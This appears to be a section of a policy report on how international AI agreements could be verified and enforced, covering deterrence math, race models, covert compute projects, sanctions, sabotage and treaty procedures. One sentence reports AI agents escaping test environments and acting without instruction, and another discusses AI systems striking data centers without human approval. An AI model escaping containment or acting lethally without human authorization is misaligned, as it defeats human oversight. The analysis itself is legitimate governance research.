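A 60% chance of finding a hidden site may deter a party with little to gain from cheating, but it may not deter one that expects cheating to bring permanent military superiority. Whether an agreement holds therefore depends on the parties' motives as well as on the inspectors' success rate.

### How likely detection must be

Let G be what a party gains from a violation that succeeds undetected, L what it loses if others catch it in time to respond, and d the probability that they do. Both are measured against keeping the agreement, which counts as zero. On average, cheating is then worth

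(1 − d) × G − d × L

This is negative, so cheating doesn't pay, when

d > G ÷ (G + L)

d has to exceed 50% if the gain equals the loss, 90% if the gain is nine times the loss, and 99% if it is 99 times the loss.

By the same condition, a regime deters a party only if G is less than d ÷ (1 − d) times L. In the earlier example of five weak sources of intelligence, the chance of finding a hidden site was 83% if the sources were independent and 60% if half of the hidden sites were well concealed. An 83% chance deters a party whose gain is up to about five times its loss, but a 60% chance deters it only up to one and a half times. Late discovery counts as failure, so if inspectors eventually find 90% of violations but half of those too late, d is only 45%, and the regime fails to deter a party even when its gain only equals its loss.

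AI is a hard case because G, the expected gain from cheating undetected, could be very large. Suppose a government would lose 1 unit if caught and gain 200 from a decisive lead over every rival. If it thinks a hidden project has a 50% chance of producing that lead, G is 100, and d, the chance of detection, has to exceed 99% to deter it. If it thinks the chance is 0.5%, G is 1 and d only has to exceed 50%. The required d depends on what the government believes about the project's chances, even if that belief is wrong.

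*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive lead is less likely than supporters of racing assume, even if AI rapidly improves itself, and that this should modestly lower the expected benefits of racing. A modest change in belief would not help inspectors much. If the government in the example cut its estimate from 50% to 25%, the required d would fall only from 99% to 98%.

Fear of the technology could do more. Suppose a hidden project would be worth W if it succeeded, but has a probability r of causing a catastrophe that costs the cheater D. Then

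G = (1 − r) × W − r × D

With L at 1, W at 9 and D at 40, the required d is 90% if the government sees no danger, 80% if it puts r at 10%, and 62% at 15%. Above about 18%, the government does better not to cheat, even if it would never be caught. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, reached a compatible result with game models of the United States and China. If the two play only once, each does best to sabotage the other, although both would grow faster by cooperating. The prospect of "wonder weapons" makes this worse, but shared risks that build up over time could make cooperation possible.

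There are two reasons not to rely on fear to prevent cheating. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that some actors might risk human extinction rather than lose, and that even responsible ones will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious may decide for everyone. Fear may also affect the terms of an agreement more than compliance with it. Frightened negotiators will set a low limit, and a party that slightly exceeds it adds little danger but gains an advantage over everyone who complies.

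L depends partly on how much a party would mind if the agreement collapsed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's Plan A, doubts that China expects to lose an open race. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in electricity, batteries and industrial robots. The AI Futures Project replied that this would weaken China's reason to sign but might strengthen America's, since a party that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. By the same logic, a party that expects to win an open race loses less by getting caught, so deterring it takes a higher d or a heavier penalty.

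### Why knowing a rival's progress can be dangerous

Inspections may also change how the parties race if the agreement is weak or breaks down. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by neglecting safety. Each of n teams has a capability c, set at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

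A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. The teams' best choice of safety, which never exceeds 1, depends on what they know:

- If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, s = µ ÷ (e × n).
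- If each team knows only its own, s = c ÷ (e × n − e + 1).
- If everybody knows everything, the leading team chooses s = lead ÷ e, where the lead is its advantage in capability over the second team.

In the last case, a leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter enemy chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, because if it took more care, the other team could overtake it by taking less. A leader that is 1 or more ahead takes no risk. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

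| Importance of skill (µ) | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own capability | Everybody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In this model, the race is always safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. When enmity is high and skill matters a lot, full openness is the most dangerous. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners only if they are weak, and a weak team wins only if the others are weaker still. When teams also know each other's capabilities, any close race leads to corner-cutting, however capable the teams are, and close races are more common than races between two weak teams. When enmity is lower and skill matters less, as in the fourth row, openness is safer than teams knowing only their own capability.

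In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. In their version, a state whose score is higher by x wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × x))

where exp is the exponential function and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if m is 1 and 95% of the time if m is 6. In the example they plot, openness is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, luck matters enough that cutting corners gains a state little, and openness helps because states that discover a wide gap stop competing so hard.

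The model also allows the losing state's carelessness to add to the danger, which seems realistic for AI, since both sides would be running powerful systems. This makes the race riskier because each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution. When neither state knows its own or the other's capabilities and enmity is at its maximum, a state may take only half as much care if the loser's safety matters as much as the winner's.

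Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with historical races, which support it unevenly. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think secrecy made this race worse. But by their own figures, the United States had built more than 1,000 by 1965, so nearly all of the build-up came after it learned the truth.

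The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 is better evidence that openness can speed up a close race. Seeing that the Soviet Union was ahead, the United States hurried its delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had five more by 1990 without provoking a race. This case poses a problem for designing inspections, because the secrecy that prevented a race also protected a bomb programme.

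It is uncertain whether AI is a decisive race in this sense. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be more decisive (high m) when developers are confident about how investment turns into progress, or when a new technology improves on an existing one. These conditions fit frontier AI fairly well as long as developers mainly scale up known methods, but not if the next advance depends on an unexpected idea.

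The effect of a wide gap also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found that a state that is behind will not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. A bitter rival that learns how far behind it is may therefore use a risky technology before catching up.

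### Revealing restraint instead of progress

These models deal with what rivals know about each other's capabilities, while inspectors mainly check whether a rival is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied how quickly rivals need to learn this about each other in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Their model has two firms, though they think it may also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a steady speed g. Once the leading firm's capability passes the level that safety research supports, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends all profits.

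Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain the safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, they can sustain it however slowly they learn about each other's progress. Between these values, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both stable, but the safe pace lasts only if each firm discovers the other's acceleration soon enough. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, this middle range runs from 0.5 to 1.

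The more dangerous the race, the longer the delay that restraint can survive. If the disaster rate is constant at 0.6, the model's equations give a limit of 0.09 units of time. At 0.9 the limit is 0.61. The units are arbitrary, but a disaster rate one and a half times as high makes the limit about seven times as long. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example to an evaluator inside the company, because a secret sprint then gains less before the rival responds.

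Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that faster detection can also do harm. In its model, firms can stop for good but cannot slow down, and each suspects that the other may be a fanatic who never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster, while if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. Here, better monitoring at first makes an immediate stop harder to sustain, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped can wait for confirmation, and if both wait, neither stops. Even faster monitoring makes an immediate stop sustainable again. An agreement could avoid this waiting by setting one date on which both sides stop and inspectors check both.

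An experiment suggests that people also react to what they see a rival do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff but added to the player's own risk of a setback, which was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%.

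In one experimental game, players were about as reckless when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Across the 338 participants analyzed, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This suggests that visible cheating may spread, but it is only weak evidence about governments, because the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance and the risk in the game fell on the player alone, whereas an AI disaster might hit everyone.

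This work favours inspections that quickly confirm restraint but reveal little about progress, such as a pass-or-fail check that a data center has stayed below its compute limit. Test scores and advance notice of large training runs also show how close the race is, which could make the parties more reckless if they expect the agreement to fail. The danger is smaller while the agreement holds, because a party that learns its rival is close behind cannot legally speed up.

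### How far a covert project could get

The value of G also depends on what a hidden project could build before anyone found it. One branch of *AI 2040: Plan A* follows a Chinese covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The scenario assumes that the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research, so the covert project has about 0.25% of the world's AI compute, or 0.5% of the amount used for research. The AI Futures Project expects the covert project to progress slowly because it has so little compute. Readers have inferred from the branch that it would reach superintelligence in about 2044, after the open project.

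The plan's supplement on covert projects, as quoted by a reader under the post *additional research for plan a*, gives a wider range. It assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both China's diversion and the United States' enforcement of the plan's rules are competent. The 80% confidence interval for what China could then obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times as many as in the scenario's branch. This figure does not allow for the chance that someone detects the project later.

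Either project is huge by the standards of most proposed treaties. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 500,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in six days and 10^27 FLOP, the highest compute limit among the main proposals, in 58 days. Such a project is tolerable under Plan A only because the plan is meant to keep the open projects ahead.

Critics asked why a covert project would need more than ten years. In the scenario, the pause begins about a year before an open race would have produced superintelligence, and the covert project can read nearly all the published research. The AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress, and that Plan A limits the discovery of new algorithms partly to keep them from covert projects. How convincing this is depends on how much research speeds up with more compute. If the remaining work would take one year with 100 million H100-equivalents,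 and the speed of research grows with compute to the power a, the covert project needs

(100,000,000 ÷ 500,000)^a years

If *a* is 1, this is 200 years. If *a* is 0.5, it is 14 years, close to the scenario's date, and if *a* is 0.25, it is less than four. The median project of 1.5 million would need about eight years with *a* at 0.5. Nobody has measured *a* for research at this level, so the scenario's reassuring date could easily be off by a decade.

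Other objections suggest that a covert project could be easier or harder than the scenario assumes. One commenter estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, so even a small share of the world's chips might be enough if somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. Another argues that most chips fail after about five years, so a 14-year project would have to replace its stock twice without being noticed. The AI Futures Project thinks somebody would very likely detect a project as large as the one in the scenario, and even more likely once reliable lie detectors and better verification exist, though the world cannot yet count on either. In *additional research for plan a*, it acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects and says that members of its team had different intuitions.

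Under Plan A, a government might gain more from openly breaking the agreement with millions of chips than from running a secret project with 500,000. The plan lets the parties keep building data centers while it restricts what they do with them. Tom Davidson calls this extra compute "dry tinder" because a party that left the agreement could quickly turn it to forbidden research. A small covert project could also prepare for a break by working out in advance which algorithms to run. An agreement that limits the number of chips would leave less to gain from breaking out.

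### Firms and states

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two AI races as barely controlled, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. The races differ most in L. A government can search a company's offices, fine it, withdraw its licence and imprison its managers, but no authority can do this to the United States or China. A company may also expect a smaller G, because its own government could take over any decisive technology it built.

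Companies are harder to restrain in one respect, because there are more of them. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, with µ at 2 and maximum enmity, the risk of disaster rises from 42% with two fully informed teams to 67% with five. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that beyond a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to be worse off if it reaches the goal. Mergers and limits on resources can help in some circumstances, and a government could impose both, but a rival might see a single merged national champion as a military project.

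The main weakness of relying on governments to police companies is that a government may want its companies to cheat. It could warn a firm before an inspection, classify the forbidden work or simply not look. Suppose a firm would gain three times as much from cheating as it would lose if caught, so that d has to exceed 75%. A regulator that catches 90% of violations would deter it. But if the firm sees a 30% chance that its government will protect it, leaving only foreign inspectors with a 20% chance of catching it, d falls to

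0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%

and cheating pays. Each side therefore needs evidence that does not pass through the other's government.

Without a regulator, companies face much the same problem as states. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when an interviewer asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In one example by Fudenberg and Koh, a leading firm that slows down for a while against a rival that never does ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had kept racing. Although this loss is small, a firm that cares only about profit would keep racing to avoid it.

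Anthropic has since tried limited unilateral restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

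On this estimate, the world gains at most half a day for each week that Anthropic delays. The gain is small because rivals can keep training and Anthropic's own researchers can keep looking for better methods. The delay may still be useful if it gives Anthropic time to fix security problems that could let someone steal a model, or if it makes other companies more willing to slow down. METR's staff inside Anthropic could confirm that pretraining had not started, which would make the delay more credible to competitors. But competitors don't have to match the delay, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

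## What happens after cheating is found

The risk of getting caught deters a party from cheating only if the others would penalize it. Before they act, they have to rule out innocent causes, work out who is responsible, judge the evidence and decide who may respond. They have to do all this before the cheater finishes the forbidden model.

### From an anomaly to an accusation

Suppose inspectors re-execute 1,000 sampled records at a declared data center and 40 of them don't match. If a faulty chip caused the mismatches, they should come from one machine and recur when engineers test it. A software update should cause the same errors at other sites that installed it. Engineers could check both explanations within days, provided the operator is required to leave the machines untouched.

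Missing chips can also have innocent explanations. In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project points out that smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unsure where China's chips are. An honest government might then be unable to show that it had complied, and the US government would probably assume the chips were in a secret project.

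Inspectors may prove that a violation took place without learning who ordered it. A data center's owner may have rented the chips to a customer, an employee may have acted alone, or hackers may have stolen access. AI agents have already broken out of test environments at American companies, so an agent could even have caused the violation without anyone instructing it to. International law normally holds a state responsible for a private firm's conduct only if the state instructed, directed or controlled it. An AI agreement could avoid this difficulty by requiring each government to prevent violations on its territory, whoever commits them.

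The other parties would still want to know whether the government was involved, and its reaction is useful evidence. A government that shuts the site within a day and hands over the logs probably didn't plan the violation, though a guilty government might sacrifice one firm to protect a larger project.

How sure the parties need to be depends on what they intend to do. Let p be the probability that the violation is real, B the benefit of responding to a real one and C the cost of responding to an innocent party. A response is worthwhile if

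p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose B is 20 for every response. If an unnecessary inspection does 1 unit of harm, inspectors should go in when p is above 5%. If wrongly cutting off a party's chip supply does 10 units of harm, p has to exceed 33%. If a mistaken air strike does 180 units, p has to exceed 90%. The remote alarm in the earlier example, with its 8% chance of being real, would justify only an inspection. If the inspection confirmed the alarm, p would rise to 89%, which is enough to justify cutting off chips but not an air strike.

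An agreement therefore needs several standards of evidence. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues uses nearly identical wording for two of them, permitting a challenge inspection on "credible information" and the use of force on "credible evidence". Force must also be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, but these conditions don't specify how certain a government must be.

Existing inspectorates use more specific tests. The OPCW names a culprit if its investigators have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the culprit carried out an attack. The IAEA can report a state if inspectors cannot verify that it has not diverted nuclear material, even if they cannot prove that it has. The IAEA's test suits AI better in one respect, because it puts the burden of proof on the party that controls the evidence. But a government that had honestly lost track of smuggled chips would also fail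 this test.

### Why nobody can take a model back

Inspectors can remove a weapons stockpile. After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships had carried nearly all of them away by June 2014.

Inspectors can watch an engineer delete a model's weights and still not know whether another copy exists, for example on a separate drive. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy them in about 13 minutes, leaving the original in place.

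Enforcement therefore has to focus on chips, which governments can still restrict, as the United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes. The treaty draft would let its Executive Council demand that a violator give up chips. Without enough chips, a model cannot serve millions of users or run large research projects. But a hundred H100s can run about a thousand copies of a large model, so a party that surrendered 99% of a 10,000-chip cluster could still run that many.

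Speed therefore matters more than the severity of the punishment. Under the draft's dispute procedure, an accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it, compared with ten days to answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the accuser then requests an inspection and the Council agrees at once, the host has 24 more hours to open the site. The procedure takes at least six days, but 10,000 H100s can reach the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in three. A site with 1,000 H100s would need 29 days, so the procedure could stop a run there if inspectors noticed it in the first three weeks.

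### North Korea and Syria

Inspectors caught North Korea early. In 1992 the IAEA analysed samples from the Yongbyon nuclear complex and found that the country had separated plutonium more than the one time it had declared. American satellite images pointed to two undeclared waste sites that could help to show how much plutonium it had made. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave the three months' notice required to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

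The IAEA reported the case to the UN Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty but imposed no penalty, and China still abstained. North Korea suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 American officials considered bombing Yongbyon, but feared a war that would devastate Seoul. Instead, they negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors.

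That deal collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it declared that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served the rest of its notice in 1993. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006. Sanctions followed but did not stop the programme, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

Detection worked in North Korea's case, but the formal response mostly failed. The negotiated freeze kept the Yongbyon reactor idle for eight years, more than the Security Council achieved. A similar delay would be valuable for AI but harder to secure. Inspectors could see that the reactor was idle, whereas a party that agreed to freeze a covert AI project could keep using the model it had already trained.

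Investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons, but the Security Council did not punish it. The Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke its commitments. In 2016 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian forces had carried out chlorine attacks. In February 2017 China and Syria's ally Russia vetoed sanctions. That October the investigators also blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and in November Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate.

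The OPCW's members got around the veto only for fact-finding, by voting in June 2018 to let the organisation name culprits itself. In April 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a mild penalty for a government that had gassed its own citizens, and Assad stayed in power for another three and a half years.

Syria needed an ally on the Security Council to shield it from punishment, but the United States and China could each veto any attempt to punish them for breaking an AI agreement. Other governments would also hesitate to accuse either country or its close allies. A country that relies on American troops or Chinese trade would risk a lot by voting against the power it depends on, and would gain only a share of the benefit if the agreement survived.

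The treaty draft has the same weakness. A challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Yet the Council reviews a state's use of force only afterwards. A government whose inspection request was blocked might therefore turn to sabotage, even though an inspection could have shown that its suspicion was wrong. Negotiators could fix this by adopting the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

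Plan A has even less procedure. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes how to destroy a rival's data centers but not how to settle a disagreement before that point, and cites the World Trade Organization's dispute system as an example of what agreements normally provide. The AI Futures Project replied that it would welcome a better structure, and that openness and bargaining would already improve on today's situation. The objection is sound, but the example partly supports the reply, because even a detailed procedure works only while the most powerful members want it to. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of its judges.

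A cheater can also use an **exit clause** to leave the agreement. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can leave with 90 days' notice. In that time, 100,000 H100 chips can perform about 3 × 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. A state that leaves to build superintelligence is unlikely to comply voluntarily. Their draft therefore keeps such a state liable to attack after it leaves, and mentions technical locks that parties could add, such as chips that need regular approval from several governments.

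### Inspections, power cuts and trade penalties

| Response | How fast it could work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Closer inspection | Days | The host can refuse entry |
| Powering down a site | Hours | The host has to carry it out |
| Withholding chips | Months to years | The cheater keeps the chips it has |
| Sanctions | Months to years | They also hurt the countries that impose them |
| Destroying data centers within reach | Hours | The other side would do the same |
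| Sabotage | Days to months | It may only cause delay, and could start a war |

Powering down a suspicious site while inspectors investigate is probably the best first step. It stops a training run at once, and the operator can switch the chips back on if the alarm was false. Ten thousand idle H100s lose around $1.2 million in value each week, assuming the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip and a five-year working life. The parties could compensate innocent operators from a common fund for far less than a single mistaken sanction would cost. A government that is cheating will refuse to cut the power, but its refusal then becomes evidence of cheating.

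Withholding chips works slowly because a cheater can keep using its existing stock. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has little more to withhold unless an agreement first restores some of that trade. China cannot directly cut off the American chip supply, but it leads in producing rare earths, most metals and many kinds of electrical equipment, and could withhold those.

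Wider sanctions are easier to impose on small countries than on large trading partners. Under the treaty draft, parties would normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force. The draft makes an exception for emergencies, and a training run that will finish next week would count as an emergency. The parties would therefore skip the steps least likely to start a war in the most dangerous cases.

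### Data centers within a rival's reach

*AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation and not a prediction, proposes that the United States and China each be able to destroy the other's new data centers without attacking its home territory. It calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending them codes. As a cruder safeguard, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each could seize the other's sites, and Kokotajlo expects that the owners would destroy their chips first to prevent their capture.

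The plan needs this threat because it lets the stock of chips keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's figures that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 (5², or 25, times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (5⁴, or about 600, times as fast). The other side would have to detect the violation, decide what to do and destroy the data centers within that time.

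Forethought worries most about the decision. A country avoids a nuclear first strike because it expects retaliation. Here, the same expectation would discourage it from punishing a cheater. Suppose the United States breaks the agreement and China sees a probability p of a disaster that would cost it D. Destroying the American sites removes a share r of the danger but costs China E, mainly because it loses its own sites in return. China should go ahead only if

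p × r × D > E

With D at 100 and E at 10, p has to exceed 10% if destruction removes all the danger. If the Americans have already copied their weights and methods to safety, and destruction removes only half the danger, p has to exceed 20%.

China has a further reason to hesitate. Each country would keep some older chips at home, out of its rival's reach. By the plan's own numbers, China would have a little over half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much after mutual destruction.

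Kokotajlo replies that the sacrifice is meant to be large, since otherwise governments would threaten each other's data centers over tariffs. On this view, a country will act if it is frightened enough and bargain if it is not. Kokotajlo concedes that there is a dangerous middle case, in which a violation is probably harmless and nobody dares to respond, but thinks even this would be safer than today's race because governments would have had years to study the technology. That reply is reasonable if the delay produces good safety research, but if it doesn't, the world will face a much faster intelligence explosion than it would have without the deal.

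The physical arrangements are also open to doubt. Whoever holds the chips may be able to disable the lock, and *5 plan A scenarios* notes that blowing up a data center is much easier than detecting such tampering from the other side of the planet. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, warns that a rival may be tempted to seize exposed data centers early or destroy them in response to a false alarm. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments abroad may become dependencies that are difficult or impossible to reverse, and Plan A would create such a dependency deliberately.

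Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb a violator's data centers without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a single false alarm could destroy much of two economies. It would also contradict what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen about human involvement in military decisions.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government could also threaten sabotage without any treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted that states would disable a rival's project before it produced superintelligence, and called the resulting deterrence "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes an escalation ladder that runs from cyberattacks and model poisoning to the destruction of data centers or chip factories. The arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is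 doing and can stop it.

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI lacks the clear red lines, visibility and attribution that made nuclear deterrence effective. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the deterrence proposal underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives the most detailed critique. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of AIs that does AI research without human help. A developer can approach that line gradually, so no single step seems to justify an attack, and the last step may come too late for anyone to respond. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a government needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Sabotage may also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged Iranian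 centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotaged each other and both kept advancing, but more slowly.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that most projections give a self-improving AI project months or years to reach superintelligence, enough time to disrupt it. They say vague red lines can still deter, since no rival has shut down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly what response that would provoke. They also argue that sabotage does not depend on attribution, because a project can fail even if its owner doesn't know who attacked it. Even a determined rival would have to spend money protecting its data centers and might choose less provocative methods.

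The comparison with the power grid is weak because automated research, unlike a blackout, is not obvious within seconds. The reply about attribution is only partly right. The project may fail, but its owner will guess who caused the failure and may retaliate against an innocent country if the guess is wrong.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that good security could also make deterrence dangerously unstable, because if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the 2025 proposal, advises against protecting projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, but the measures that keep saboteurs out also keep thieves from stealing the weights.

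MIRI proposes drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other governments can observe these more easily, and they could act before a dangerous model existed. Deterrence would then rely on the same chip counts and inspections as an agreement, so the two approaches are less opposed than their supporters suggest. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to lead to verification because deterrence gives states a reason to want verification.

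The final step in the same institute's treaty draft is also force. The draft permits cyberattacks, seizure of chips and strikes on AI hardware, with limits meant to prevent abuse. The attacker must publicly state its targets and when it will stop, and it may not annex territory or try to change a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues argue that states would consider such attacks anyway, and that clear rules make misuse less likely.

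Those rules are most credible against small countries. Scher and colleagues cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025, neither of which risked nuclear retaliation. The United States would probably not accept a Chinese missile strike on Virginia, even if a treaty defined it as a protective action. Between nuclear powers, covert sabotage and trade penalties are more credible than bombing but less likely to stop a project.

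### Punishing firms

A government can penalize its own firms in many ways, but the penalties have to be large enough to deter cheating. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The European Union can fine one up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.8 billion for a company with sales of $60 billion. Under the previous section's condition for deterrence, even that fine would deter a firm with a 50% chance of getting caught only if the firm expected to gain less than $1.8 billion by cheating.

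Withdrawing a firm's licence to train or sell models would cost it much more. But the more the economy depends on that firm, the less believable the threat is. A regulator could suspend only the right to train new models and let existing services continue, which would spare customers and still remove the reason to cheat.

**Liability** makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. This gives the firm a reason to be careful with products that might injure someone, but a secret training run may break a treaty without harming anybody. In the worst cases, the damage would exceed everything the firm owns, so the firm would never pay for most of it.

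**Criminal penalties** punish the people who make the decisions. American law already allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for wilful breaches of export controls. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make banned activities a crime, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could do the same for AI. They also raise the possibility of treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. Such penalties might deter an executive who would not be deterred by a corporate fine, but they would also make an employee who had taken part in a violation more afraid to report it. Prosecutors could reduce that fear by offering immunity to the first person who comes forward.

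A government may not want to punish its own companies, so an agreement could require each party to report what it did about every confirmed violation. The other parties could then see whether a government repeatedly failed to punish its companies.

### Firms that move and countries that stay out

A firm that faces prison or closure might move to a country outside the agreement. Its model weights would fit on one portable drive, and some of its researchers would follow. Finding chips would be harder. The treaty draft would bar parties from selling AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement without special approval. Because so few factories make advanced chips, this would keep most new projects abroad small.

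It would not remove the chips already there. On the earlier figures, about 18% of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China, or 3.6 million of 20 million H100-equivalents. A runaway firm would need less than 1% of those 3.6 million to perform 10^26 operations in three months. The countries that hold most of them therefore have to join early, while a country with almost no chips can stay out for years without much danger.

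Governments can also prosecute their own citizens for what they do abroad. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to apply their criminal law to banned activities by their nationals anywhere in the world. Under a similar rule for AI, an American researcher who moved to a non-member country to continue forbidden work would risk prosecution on returning home. The rule would not apply to that country's own citizens.

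Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. Scher and colleagues propose offering other governments security and access to AI infrastructure if they join, and sanctioning those that refuse. Friedman expects these governments to bargain hard over exemptions, technology and security guarantees. Each concession would add to the burden of the agreement, but exempting a country with many chips would do the most damage, because companies could move there to avoid the limits.
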